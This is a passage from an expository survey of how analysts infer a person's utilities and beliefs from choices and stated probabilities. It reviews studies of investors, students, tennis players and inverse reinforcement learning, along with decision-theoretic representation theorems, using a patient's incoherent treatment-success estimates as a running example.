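Wolff and Folli came up with this model after their first experiment surprised them. They showed participants up to 360 of the earlier choices, expecting more information to make people more consistent, but on average it did not. According to the model, this is because information makes people surer when it agrees with what they already think and less sure when it doesn't. Since they already knew this result when they came up with the model, their later experiments are better evidence for it. In one, they asked for the same probabilities again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and participants often gave different answers.

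An analyst would use the patient's reports differently under these two explanations. If reports and choices are draws from the same range, a report is a noisy measure of the belief behind the choice, and asking several times should make the estimate more accurate. If people think harder when asked for a probability than when choosing, asking several times will only give a better measure of the belief they report, rather than the one behind their choice.

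### Investors who barely act on their expectations

Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, found only a loose connection between beliefs and choices even when people had their savings at risk rather than the small stakes of a laboratory. They surveyed clients of Vanguard, a large American asset manager, and compared the answers with the clients' actual accounts. Changes in an investor's beliefs did not help predict when the investor would trade, but they did help predict what the investor bought or sold once they traded.

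The data cover 46,419 responses between 2017 and 2020, from people who held an average of about $520,000 with the firm. In a standard model of investment, the share of wealth that a person should hold in stocks is

(expected stock return − safe return) / (γ × variance of stock returns)

where γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. With γ between 4 and 6, and returns that vary as much as they have in the past, an extra percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points. Giglio and colleagues found an increase of 0.7.

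This shows how preference inference can go wrong. An analyst who put the stated expectations into the formula and solved for γ would get 36, while experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. Someone with a γ of 36 should own almost no stocks, but the average respondent had 67.5% of their portfolio in them. The investors' stated expectations probably affect their portfolios less than the formula assumes, so the analyst would be mistaking this weak effect for extreme risk aversion.

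Some of the gap comes from errors in people's survey answers. The survey measured each person's expected return twice, once directly and once through probabilities for five ranges of returns, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.49. When Giglio and colleagues used each measure to correct for errors in the other, the estimated effect rose from 0.7 to 1.18. The corrected estimate would still be too low if people made similar errors in both answers. Giglio and colleagues consider this quite possible, but they doubt that it explains much of the remaining gap.

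Much of the rest seems to come from obstacles between belief and action, such as taxes on selling, inattention and lack of confidence. In tax-advantaged retail accounts, the effect was 3.55 for clients who logged in often, traded a lot and were extremely confident in their answers. That is close to the model's prediction, but the estimate is imprecise (standard error 1.33).

People's beliefs about different subjects are also correlated, which can make any one belief appear to affect their choices less. Choukhmane and Earnest (2026), in *Correlated Beliefs*, simulated people who choose how much to save, spend and invest. Their stockholding responded 21% less to expected stock returns when their beliefs about different subjects were correlated, as in the data, than when only one belief varied at a time. These simulated people did act on their beliefs, so a weak response to one stated belief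 does not prove that someone ignores it. The response may look weak because the analyst did not ask about the person's other beliefs.

### People who may decide some other way

A more worrying explanation for the weak link is that some people do not consult their beliefs at all. Almost half of the Dutch population report that they rely mostly on family, friends or professionals for important financial decisions. Others use rules of thumb, such as subtracting their age from 100 and putting that percentage of their portfolio into stocks. Drerup, Enke and von Gaudecker (2017) argue in *The precision of subjective data and the explanatory power of economic models* that such people have little reason to form careful expectations, so their survey answers will be vague and unstable.

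In a survey in August 2013, 2,072 people who managed their household's finances in the Netherlands described their expectations for the Amsterdam stock index by distributing balls over eight ranges of possible returns. A month later, they gave a single best estimate of the return. One in ten participants received money according to the accuracy of their answers. The two estimates differed by 11.2 percentage points on average, even though the index had changed little in the meantime.

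Drerup and colleagues gave each person two scores. One combined expected returns, uncertainty about them, attitude to risk, and characteristics such as wealth and age, all of which should matter in an economic model of investing. The other measured how precise the person's beliefs were, based mainly on how closely the two estimates agreed, how confident the person was and how easy they found the tasks. Among people at the 90th percentile of precision, the predicted chance of owning investments such as stocks rose from just below 20% to 70% as the economic score went from low to high. Among those at the 10th percentile, it varied by only about 25 percentage points and never went above 30%.

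Wealth has a strong effect on stock ownership, so beliefs and risk attitudes account for only part of these differences. But the pattern remained when Drerup and colleagues used only expected returns as the economic score. Optimists were then about twice as likely as pessimists to own stocks if their beliefs were precise, but expected returns made almost no difference for people with imprecise beliefs.

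The obvious objection is that this is just measurement error. If many respondents with imprecise answers were guessing, their answers would predict little even if every one of them had a firm private belief and acted on it. Drerup and colleagues give three reasons to think otherwise:

- Averaging two noisy measures of a belief should give a better prediction than using either alone, but adding the second estimate hardly helped.
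- People with imprecise beliefs were less likely to own stocks. Careless answers alone would make ownership harder to predict, but would not make it rarer.
- In a German experiment by Huck and colleagues, less sophisticated households also responded less when the experimenters changed their incentives.

The first argument is not very strong, because if the single estimate was much noisier than the ball task, it would get almost no weight in the best average even if measurement error were the only problem. The second is also inconclusive, since people who answer carelessly may be less likely to own stocks for other reasons. The German result is the most persuasive, because the experimenters set the incentives themselves and did not need to rely on what people said they believed. Probably both explanations are partly true, and we cannot tell from the Dutch data how many people each one fits.

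The Dutch participants could not have given the patient's answers, because they put each ball into only one range, which made every set of probabilities coherent. Vanguard's survey also required probabilities to add up to 100%. Drerup and colleagues treat violations of the laws of probability as another symptom of vague beliefs, which is plausible, but they did not test this here. The election experiment allowed participants to give incoherent probabilities, and their stated beliefs had some connection with their prices.

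### Beliefs that people adjust to fit their choices

Even when people's stated beliefs closely match their choices, the choices may have come first. A patient who has already refused a treatment may understate its chance of success to feel better about the decision. An analyst who used that stated belief to explain the refusal would mistake an effect of the choice for its cause.

Zafar (2010), in *Can Subjective Expectations Data Be Used in Choice Models?*, tested whether students report beliefs that justify their choice of college major. In a first survey, 161 second-year students at Northwestern University gave the percent chance of various outcomes in each major they could choose, such as enjoying the courses or finding an acceptable job. A year later, 117 of them answered again for some of the majors. If students were justifying their choices, they should have become more positive about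 the major they had chosen and more negative about those they had rejected.

Students mostly did not change their beliefs to favor the major they had chosen. They became less optimistic about enjoying the courses in their own major as well as in others. Zafar made 20 comparisons between changes in beliefs about the chosen major and changes in beliefs about majors that students had never pursued. Three were statistically significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. The result was also three out of 20 among students who had not yet declared a major at the first survey and so had no official choice to defend.

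Zafar also found little sign that students put less thought into majors they had rejected. They rounded their answers about as much for these majors as for their own, apart from answers near 0% and 100%, and were no worse at remembering whether their beliefs had gone up or down. In most cases 50% was not the most common answer. Students ranked majors by expected income in an order similar to that of earlier graduates' earnings.

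These results are encouraging, but students choosing a major are close to an ideal case. As Zafar notes, they were already thinking hard about the decision and could still easily change their minds. A patient who has permanently refused an operation has more reason to defend the choice. The study also did not check whether the students' answers obeyed the rules of probability, so it supports using stated beliefs in general more than using incoherent ones.

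An analyst can misjudge how much beliefs affect choices if those beliefs are correlated with tastes, even when people have considered them carefully and report them honestly. Wiswall and Zafar estimated a model of how students choose a major, using the students' own expectations. Expected earnings and perceived ability mattered, but differences in taste mattered most. Students' tastes were correlated with their earnings expectations, and analyses that ignored this overstated the importance of earnings. If patients who dislike hospitals also tend to be pessimistic about treatment, an analyst could similarly mistake some of the effect of their dislike for an effect of their pessimism.

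### What the patient may have acted on

The patient may have refused with a 70% chance of success in mind, in which case u, the utility of their present condition, is at least 0.70. This is most plausible if the patient thought about the odds before deciding, is confident in the 70%, and gives a similar answer when asked again. The Vanguard clients who came closest to the standard model were attentive and confident, and among the Dutch savers, beliefs mattered most for those whose answers agreed with each other.

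The patient may instead have used some other decision weight. Suppose the Bayesian sampler describes the patient, with the same eight imagined cases per question and underlying 62.5% chance of success as before. If the patient imagined eight new cases when making the decision, the weight would be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 about 73% of the time, and below 0.5 or above 0.7 otherwise. The lower bound on u would vary with the weight, but the patient's reports would still be a rough guide to it. The reports would be less useful if the patient worked out the 70% only because someone asked. The refusal might then have rested on a vaguer, more pessimistic impression, perhaps with a weight of 0.3, and the analyst could conclude only that u is at least 0.30.

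The patient may also have used no probability. Perhaps a sister advised against the treatment, or the patient refuses all operations as a rule. The refusal is then compatible with any value of u from 0 to 1. An analyst who assumed expected utility would still get a lower bound of 0.50 or 0.70 from the formula, and nothing in the calculation would show that the bound was meaningless.

The patient's incoherence is a reason to take this last possibility seriously, because the gap between their two answers may mean they had never given the odds much thought. The analyst could ask whether they would have accepted the treatment if its chance of success had been 95%. A patient who says yes probably does pay attention to probabilities. One who says no may be almost content with their present condition, or may have decided on other grounds. To find out which, the analyst would have to ask why they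 refused.

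## Can choices alone separate what a person wants from what the person believes?

Choices alone cannot separate what people want from what they believe unless the analyst assumes a good deal about their wants or how they form beliefs, even if they are coherent and always act on their beliefs. Suppose the analyst sees only the patient's refusal and not their answers. The refusal could come from a patient who thought the treatment had a 90% chance of success and so must be almost content with their present condition (u at least 0.9), or from one who gave it a 10% chance and may be miserable (u as low as 0.1).

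Watching the same decision many times would not help much. Say the patient faces it every week, follows the softmax formula with σ = 0.1, and refuses 73% of the time. The log of the odds of refusal is (u − p)/σ, so an analyst who knows σ can work out that u is 0.1 higher than p. But u could be 0.8 and p 0.7, or u could be 0.3 and p 0.2. More weeks of data would give a more precise estimate of the difference but would not determine u or p.

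Manski argues that economists have overlooked this problem when interpreting the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three are selfish, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. With $10 to split, they would make these offers:

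| Chance of acceptance, according to the proposer | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

### More unknowns than observations

The problem gets worse when people make a series of choices, because each choice depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. Rawat and Rust count the quantities an analyst would have to recover. Take a person who can be in any of 10 states and has 2 possible actions in each. The most that their behaviour can reveal is how often they choose the first action in each state, which is 10 numbers. The unknowns are:

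- one discount factor, β, which measures how much the person cares about the future
- 10 rewards, if the analyst already knows the reward for one of the two actions in each state
- 200 beliefs, one for each combination of a state, an action and a possible next state.

That makes 211 unknowns and 10 observations. If the person's beliefs are coherent, the probabilities of the 10 possible next states must add up to 1 for each of the 20 pairs of state and action, which removes 20 unknowns and leaves 191. An analyst who allows for incoherent beliefs can't use this rule. But 10 observations are far too few to determine even 191 unknowns, so allowing for incoherence makes the problem only slightly worse.

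### Different rewards, same behaviour

Rewards remain ambiguous even if the analyst somehow knows all 200 beliefs and the discount factor. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of action a in state s, that is, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the person expects to follow. With Q in place of expected utility, the sum in the softmax formula is the same for every action in a state, so dividing one probability by another cancels it:

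log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ

Choices reveal only the differences between action values. Adding 5 to the value of every action in a state would change nothing the analyst could observe.

Many sets of rewards produce the same differences. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

r*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

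where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping. In effect, it pays the person in advance for heading towards states with a high h and takes the payment back when they arrive. The payments cancel over time, except for −h(s), which is the same for every action in state s. The person therefore behaves exactly as before.

For example, suppose the patient gives the treatment a 50% chance of success and u is 0.6. The treatment is worth 0.5 to them, so they usually decline. A second patient does not care whether the treatment works but gets 0.5 from being treated. (Setting β to 1, h to 1 for the cured state and h to 0 elsewhere turns the first patient into the second.) Both value treatment at 0.5 and their present condition at 0.6, so they refuse equally often. If they are offered a treatment that both believe has a 95% chance of success,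 the first patient will probably accept, but the second still values it at 0.5 and will probably decline.

An analyst can always fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the log of how often the person chooses it. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It amounts to assuming that people like whatever they do, and it is useless for predicting their choices in a new situation.

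Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers get zero reward from giving up on a story. That seems reasonable, but a wrong assumption of this kind would fit past behaviour just as well as a right one. Calculating u from the patient's refusal also depends on assuming that the patient cares only about the result of the treatment. A patient terrified of needles might refuse even if u were well below p.

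### Preferring the simplest explanation

A patient who enjoys treatment and does not care about being cured sounds far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such explanations. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs, so it could include incoherent beliefs too. Without restrictions on the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the rewards.

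Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
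- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

A program for any of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation that fits the behaviour can have a much shorter program, because that program must produce the same behaviour.

The most troubling alternative changes the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and has the planner choose the option with the lowest expected utility, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the patient's case, success is now worth −1, failure 0 and the present condition −u. The patient refuses treatment when −u is below −p, which is exactly when u is above p. The reversed program is only slightly longer than the original, but an assistant that relied on it would try to make the treatment fail.

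Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture that the correct one is much more complicated. Their main evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the correct explanation is complicated, but so is the behaviour it has to explain. If human brains really contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may include both. The three absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the correct one, because they would have to contain that program and add to it. The argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture and is the stronger of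 the two.

More data about choices would not reveal the reversal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that observing someone in enough well-chosen environments can remove much of the usual ambiguity about rewards, but the reversed patient would make the same choices as the original in every environment. Hearing the patient say that they want to be cured would not settle the question either, because speaking is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own goals would say the same thing. To learn anything from the statement, the analyst has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that observation alone can't establish them. People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

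This obstacle is smaller in practice than it sounds. Hardly anyone would dispute that people mostly try to get what they want, and that assumption alone excludes the reversed patient. Assuming that the patient maximises expected utility and cares about being cured excludes the other absurd explanations. But the analyst still has to separate u from p, and no equally obvious assumption does that. Some patients are pessimistic about treatment and others don't much mind being ill, and neither attitude is absurd.

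### What researchers assume instead

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming rational expectations. The analyst estimates the true chances from data and treats them as the person's beliefs. In the example with 10 states, this fills in all 200 missing numbers. If the analyst also assumes a discount factor and the reward for one action in each state, only 10 unknown rewards remain for the 10 observations. In the patient example, an analyst with hospital records showing a 60% success rate would conclude that u is at least 0.6, whatever the patient said.

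Nobody with incoherent beliefs can have rational expectations, because true probabilities are coherent. Incoherent answers are weaker evidence against the assumption, since a person might hold accurate beliefs and report them with random error. But Manski finds rational expectations implausible for coherent people too. To learn the true probabilities, people would have to solve the same problems as economists, who have limited data and often disagree. He points to three studies of students' choices about college:

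- Freeman assumed that students expect to earn the average income of an earlier group who chose the same major.
- Willis and Rosen assumed that students know how their ability will affect their income.
- Manski himself, with Wise, assumed that students judge a college by comparing their own test score with the average there.

If students ignore their own ability when predicting their income, an analyst who assumes they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about income.

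Sometimes it seems safer to assume what people want and infer their beliefs. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that professional tennis players serve to win. For ten pairings of elite players, the paper estimates how likely a serve to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body was to land in, and how likely the server was then to win the rally. It also estimates what the server would have to believe about these chances for their choices to make sense. These inferred beliefs often differed from the actual chances. If Rafael Nadal had served in the best directions given the actual chances, he would have won an estimated 91.5% of his service games against Novak Djokovic instead of 71%, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. Anderson and colleagues attribute most such losses to mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to plan.

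Even with the reward known, inferring beliefs from choices required further assumptions. Estimating each server's beliefs without restrictions would have required 1,788 probabilities, so Anderson and colleagues used a formula with 32 parameters. The results also depended on how far ahead they assumed players plan. If Nadal was trying to win the whole game when he served to Roger Federer, his choices implied beliefs under which he would win only 64% of his service games. If he was thinking only about the current point, the figure was 81%, much closer to the 79% he actually won. The shorter horizon also fit the data better. But every version of the model assumes that players have coherent beliefs, because it sets the chance of a fault to one minus the chance that the serve lands in. It would therefore represent a player's incoherent beliefs as false but coherent.

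Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used data from the same tennis project but assumed that players are perfect maximisers who may enjoy some ways of winning more than others. Dupuy estimated that 119 of 151 players preferred winning points in long rallies to winning them directly with the serve, though the estimate was statistically significant for only 76. These players served more safely than they would have if they had cared only about winning. Dupuy notes that professionals often talk about enjoying their tennis and spend about 90% of their practice time on rallies. But players would also serve too safely if they underestimated how many points a riskier serve would win.

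The two studies concern different decisions (where to serve and how much risk to take), so both could be right. But both consider players who could win more often by serving differently. Anderson and colleagues attribute this mainly to false beliefs, while Dupuy attributes it to taste, and each explanation follows largely from the study's initial assumptions. If it is this hard to be sure what tennis players want, an analyst is unlikely to know in advance what a patient wants.

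Another approach is to observe people in more than one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are enough to recover the rewards, up to a constant, if the chances of moving between states or the discount factors differ sufficiently. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition. With 10 states, the two environments have 20 unknown state values in total, and the analyst needs 19 independent equations linking them. The remaining unknown is the constant, which does not affect choices. In the same way, offering a treatment with a 95% chance of success separated the patient who wanted a cure from the one who merely enjoyed treatment.

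That test worked because both patients believed the 95%. The proofs likewise require the analyst to know what people believe in each environment. Without that knowledge, each new environment in the 10-state example adds 10 observations but up to 200 unknown beliefs. An experimenter can reduce this problem by using chances that people can check, such as draws from a box of coloured balls, but a hospital can't do that with the odds of a cure.

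A sufficiently detailed theory of how people learn can also replace some knowledge of their beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses people who decide how much attention to give their options before choosing. In the simplest version of the theory, an analyst can recover part of what people want without knowing their initial beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Recovering the rest without that knowledge is much harder, but an analyst who managed it could then work out the initial beliefs from people's choices. However, the theory represents those beliefs as a probability distribution, so it again assumes that they are coherent.

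### Asking people what they believe

Manski concludes that the study of decisions under uncertainty "cannot prosper on choice data alone" and that economists should ask people for their subjective probabilities. They can use the answers to test or replace assumptions such as rational expectations.

Koşar and O'Dea (2022), in *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models*, explain how asking people about their beliefs helps researchers study decisions about saving and work. Someone who saves a lot may be patient, or may expect the government to cut Social Security payments before they retire. Their savings alone don't distinguish these explanations, but a researcher can ask what payments they expect. Koşar and O'Dea also point out that to predict how people would respond to a new policy, an analyst has to know how their beliefs would change, which a survey of their current beliefs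 does not measure. For instance, if a hospital improved its treatment, a patient's earlier answers would not show how much more hopeful the patient would become.

Incoherent answers bring back some of the ambiguity that the survey was meant to remove. A coherent patient who acts on their stated belief gives the analyst the value of p directly. When a patient says 70% for success and 50% for failure, the analyst has to make a further assumption about how these answers relate to the decision weight, and can't tell from the refusal whether that assumption is right.

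The answers still help narrow the range of u. With no information about p, the refusal is compatible with any u from 0 to 1. If the analyst assumes only that p was between the 50% implied by one answer and the 70% given in the other, u must be at least 0.5. This excludes half of the possible values, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which answer was wrong. The assumption is weaker than rational expectations, but it would fail if the patient had acted on a vaguer and more pessimistic impression.

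Asking for a single number may also be part of the problem. Manski considers the possibility that beliefs have only some of the structure of a probability distribution, and suggests letting people answer with ranges. The patient might then put the chance of success at 50% to 70% and the chance of failure at 30% to 50%. These ranges are consistent with each other, and the original answers of 70% and 50% may have been the top of each range.

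## Does a person with incoherent beliefs have utilities that can be recovered?

An analyst can in principle recover the utilities of a person with incoherent beliefs, as long as the person chooses consistently among some simple gambles. The patient's refusal alone can't separate u, the utility of their present condition, from p, the chance of success they acted on. But decision theorists consider what an analyst could learn from a person's preferences among many options, including hypothetical ones. If the patient treats a coin toss as an even chance, their preferences among bets on the coin could reveal u, whatever they believe about the treatment. This requires an assumption about how people combine beliefs with utilities, and experiments suggest that few people follow the usual rule exactly.

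### Representation theorems

A representation theorem starts with a list of axioms about preferences. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, the theorem guarantees that exactly one probability function and one utility function make the person an expected utility maximiser. (The zero point and unit of the utility function remain arbitrary, as always.)

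The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926, and Savage published the best-known one in 1954. Ramsey's idea was to measure utilities first and use them to measure probabilities. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, describes the second stage. The analyst finds a best, a middling and a worst outcome such that the person is indifferent between two options: the middling outcome for certain, or a bet that gives the best outcome if an event E happens and the worst if it doesn't. If the person maximises expected utility, then

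p(E) = [U(middling) − U(worst)] / [U(best) − U(worst)]

If the middling outcome is 60% of the way from the worst to the best, the person gives E a probability of 0.6.

An analyst can learn more from Ramsey's method than from a single refusal because the method compares the same outcomes across many gambles on different events.

### Other beliefs and utilities that fit the same preferences

It is easy to read too much into the word "unique" in these theorems. Savage's theorem says that only one *probability function* fits a person's preferences if the person maximises expected utility. Other kinds of belief may fit equally well if the person follows a different rule, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed in 2000. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give an example that replaces each probability p with

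1/(1 − p) − 2

or with infinity when p is 1. An event with a probability of 0.2 gets −0.75, one with 0.5 gets 0, and one with 0.9 gets 8. These numbers break every axiom of probability, but they rank events in the same order as p does. Someone who had these beliefs, and who converted each number back to p before working out expected utility, would make exactly the same choices as someone with ordinary probabilities.

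Changing the assumed decision rule can change the inferred utilities too. Suppose one patient maximises expected utility and assigns 0 to failure, 0.5 to their present condition and 1 to success. A second patient assigns 1, 2 and 4 to the same outcomes and values a gamble by its geometric mean, calculated by raising each utility to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of success or failure is worth 0.5 to the first patient and √(1 × 4) = 2 to the second, so both are indifferent between this gamble and their present condition. They also agree about every other gamble over these outcomes, because the second patient's value is always 4 to the power of the first patient's expected utility. Yet the present condition is halfway between failure and success for the first patient and only a third of the way for the second. An analyst can use either description to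 predict choices, but has to decide which rule the patient really follows to know how much a cure would mean to them.

Another difficulty is that the value of a prize may depend on the event that delivers it, which economists call state-dependent utility. *Do Decision Makers Have Subjective Probabilities?* (Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame, 2022) quotes an example from Edi Karni: a leg injury may reverse someone's preference between hiking and going to a concert. Suppose the patient bets money on their treatment as if it had a 60% chance of success. They might believe this and value money equally whether they are sick or well, or they might think the chance is 50% but value money 1.5 times as much if they are well. They would make the same bets either way, because money paid after a success counts 1.5 times as much in their decisions as money paid after a failure. Savage's theorem gives a probability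 of 0.6 only because it assumes that the value of money doesn't depend on the patient's health.

Meacham and Weisberg raise the more basic objection that a person's preferences may fit a set of beliefs and utilities that the person does not have. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers to keep her safe. An analyst who applied the theorem would wrongly conclude that he still has his old beliefs and utilities.

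Meacham and Weisberg argue that a representation theorem doesn't establish that people's preferences come from their beliefs and utilities. That is a further claim about psychology, which needs its own evidence. They think the evidence is against any strict connection through expected utility. For instance, many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

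Zynda concluded that only what the many possible representations have in common is real, namely the order in which a person ranks events by probability. Meacham and Weisberg object that people can also think one event is *much* more likely than another, and that this affects what they do. Zynda's view would also be a problem for preference inference, because if the patient merely ranked success above or below other events, we could not infer a number for u from their refusal.

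### A theorem for people with incoherent beliefs

Savage's theorem can describe only people whose choices reflect coherent beliefs. Elliott's *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* proves a theorem for people with incoherent beliefs, which may violate additivity and monotonicity. These people may even doubt logical truths. The theorem requires them to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of two-outcome gambles.

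Elliott writes [A, E; B] for a gamble that gives A if E happens and B otherwise. The theorem covers such a gamble only if the person believes that A implies E and that B implies that E did not happen. The possible results of a coin gamble are therefore "a cure, and the coin landed heads" and "no cure, and the coin landed tails", rather than just "a cure" and "no cure". The utility of each outcome then already includes any effect of the event. For example, money after a successful treatment and money after a failed one are separate outcomes with their own utilities, so the theorem does not have to assume that money is worth the same in both cases.

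The analyst then works in three steps:

1. Find an event that the person treats as an even chance, such as a coin landing heads. If the person prefers A to B but is indifferent between [A, heads; B] and [B, heads; A], they must give heads and tails the same weight.
2. Use such events to compare differences in utility. Someone who prefers [A, heads; D] to [B, heads; C] must have U(A) + U(D) greater than U(B) + U(C), so the gap between A and B is bigger than the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons like this determine the whole utility function, apart from its zero point and unit.
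3. Use the utilities to measure the person's belief in any other event, with the same formula as Ramsey's.

The utilities come entirely from gambles on even chances, such as coin tosses. A person's confusion about a treatment therefore can't affect the utilities unless the person is also confused about coin tosses.

Elliott needs ten axioms about preferences, along with three that specify which outcomes and gambles the theorem covers. The most important requirements are that:

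- the person can rank all the outcomes and gambles in the class, and the ranking is transitive
- replacing one even-chance event with another, or an outcome with an equally good one, makes no difference to the value of an even-chance gamble
- a gamble is never better than its best outcome
- there are enough outcomes and gambles for the comparisons, and no outcome is infinitely better than another
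- every gamble in the class is exactly as good as some outcome or some even-chance gamble
- the belief that the analyst calculates for an event is the same whichever outcomes the gamble uses.

These axioms put few limits on how beliefs about different events fit together. In one of Elliott's examples, a person believes P to degree 0.75 but "P or Q" only to degree 0.25, although "P or Q" must be true whenever P is. This is the same kind of error as in the Linda problem. The theorem allows it because someone can value a gamble on P highly and a gamble on "P or Q" much less without violating the axioms.

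The patient's kind of incoherence is an exception. A gamble that gives A if the treatment succeeds and B otherwise is the same as one that gives B if the treatment fails and A otherwise, so the formula always produces beliefs in success and failure that add up to 1. If the theorem applies to the patient, their reports of 70% and 50% can't both match the beliefs behind their choices. The theorem may not apply, because people sometimes respond to how a question describes an event. A patient who liked the gamble when the doctor described it in terms of success but not in terms of failure would have no single value for it.

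Elliott thinks the last requirement on the list is the least plausible, because it demands extraordinary consistency. Without it, the analyst gets a range for each belief instead of a number. Suppose someone places the value of one gamble on an event halfway between the values of its two outcomes, and the value of a second gamble on the same event a quarter of the way from the worse outcome to the better. The range is then 0.25 to 0.5. Elliott interprets the range as a limit on what the person might believe, since they could have a vague belief or a precise one that they apply inconsistently. The utilities are as precise as before, because the analyst has already found them from the even-chance gambles.

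Other limits are harder to remove. The analyst has to know in advance which events and outcomes the person has attitudes about, and the person must never mistake a possible event for an impossible one. The theorem also assumes that the person neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. Elliott says that whether ordinary people come close to satisfying the axioms is an empirical question, but thinks expected utility theory will probably be roughly right for very simple gambles and less accurate for complicated ones.

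### Weaker demands on choices, stronger demands on beliefs

Neth makes the opposite compromise, allowing people to choose very badly as long as their judgments about which events are more likely are coherent. For example, a person might have these two options:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96.

The first option gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, but most people in an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete chose the second. Ramsey's method can't measure the beliefs of people who choose like this, because they don't maximise expected utility.

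Neth uses only bets that give the better of two prizes if an event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. If the patient would rather bet on the treatment's success than on drawing a red ball, they think success is more likely. The analyst can turn these comparisons into a number by imagining a lottery with, say, 100 tickets that the patient considers equally likely to win. If the patient thinks success is at least as likely as the winning ticket being among 58 given tickets, but not as likely as it being among 59, then p is between 0.58 and 0.59. More tickets would narrow this range.

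For this to work, the patient must be able to rank all such bets, and their ranking must not depend on the size of the prizes. They must never prefer a chance of the better prize to having it for certain. If they would rather bet on one event than another, they must still prefer that bet when both bets also pay out on a third event that cannot occur together with either of the first two. This last axiom rules out non-additive beliefs, and Neth acknowledges that the theorem does not cover people who have them.

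The method gives the analyst p but not u, because it needs only two outcomes, one better than the other. The method would still help if the patient's reports were incoherent but their bets were coherent, as might happen if they have a coherent belief and report it with random error. The analyst could measure p from the bets and infer from the refusal that u is at least p, although that inference assumes the patient maximised expected utility when refusing.

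### Whether real choices meet the requirements

Savage, Elliott and Neth all assume that the probability a person gives an event does not depend on the prize. Ronayne and colleagues tested this with boxes of 20 red and yellow balls. Participants won a prize if a red ball came out of the box they chose. They could see all the balls in some boxes, which held between 2 and 14 red ones. In another box they could see only 10 of the balls, of which 3 were red. Each participant compared this half-hidden box with seven fully visible ones, for prizes of $1, $5 and $20. If the assumption holds, a participant who preferred the half-hidden box to one with 6 red balls, but not to one with 8, should have made the same choices for every prize.

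Of 1,200 participants recruited online, 67% made choices that varied with the prize. The share was 47% among the 664 who took at least 30 seconds and whose choices for each prize made sense on their own, and also 47% in a smaller group of highly rated workers. It fell to 30% when a simpler layout encouraged consistent answers. Ronayne and colleagues conclude that about half of people do not have subjective probabilities.

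That conclusion seems too strong, because occasional lapses could produce similar figures. Suppose everyone has a fixed belief but, for each prize, has a one-in-five chance of switching to the visible boxes one box later than usual. All three answers would then match with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so 48% of people would fail the test. Ronayne and colleagues found no common pattern in the failures, and the overall distribution of answers hardly changed with the prize, as one would expect from lapses. They doubt that lapses explain the failures, because participants could see and correct all their choices on one page, and because those who answered a set of probability questions correctly failed more often. Larger prizes may also have affected different people in opposite ways.

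Under Elliott's theorem, these failures would widen the range for each belief but would not change the utilities. Failures of expected utility would be more serious. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021), participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts 20 times, at different exchange rates. One account paid out if a simulated stock price ended up in a certain range, and the other paid out if it didn't. Each division was therefore a two-outcome gamble, the kind for which Elliott hopes expected utility is nearly correct.

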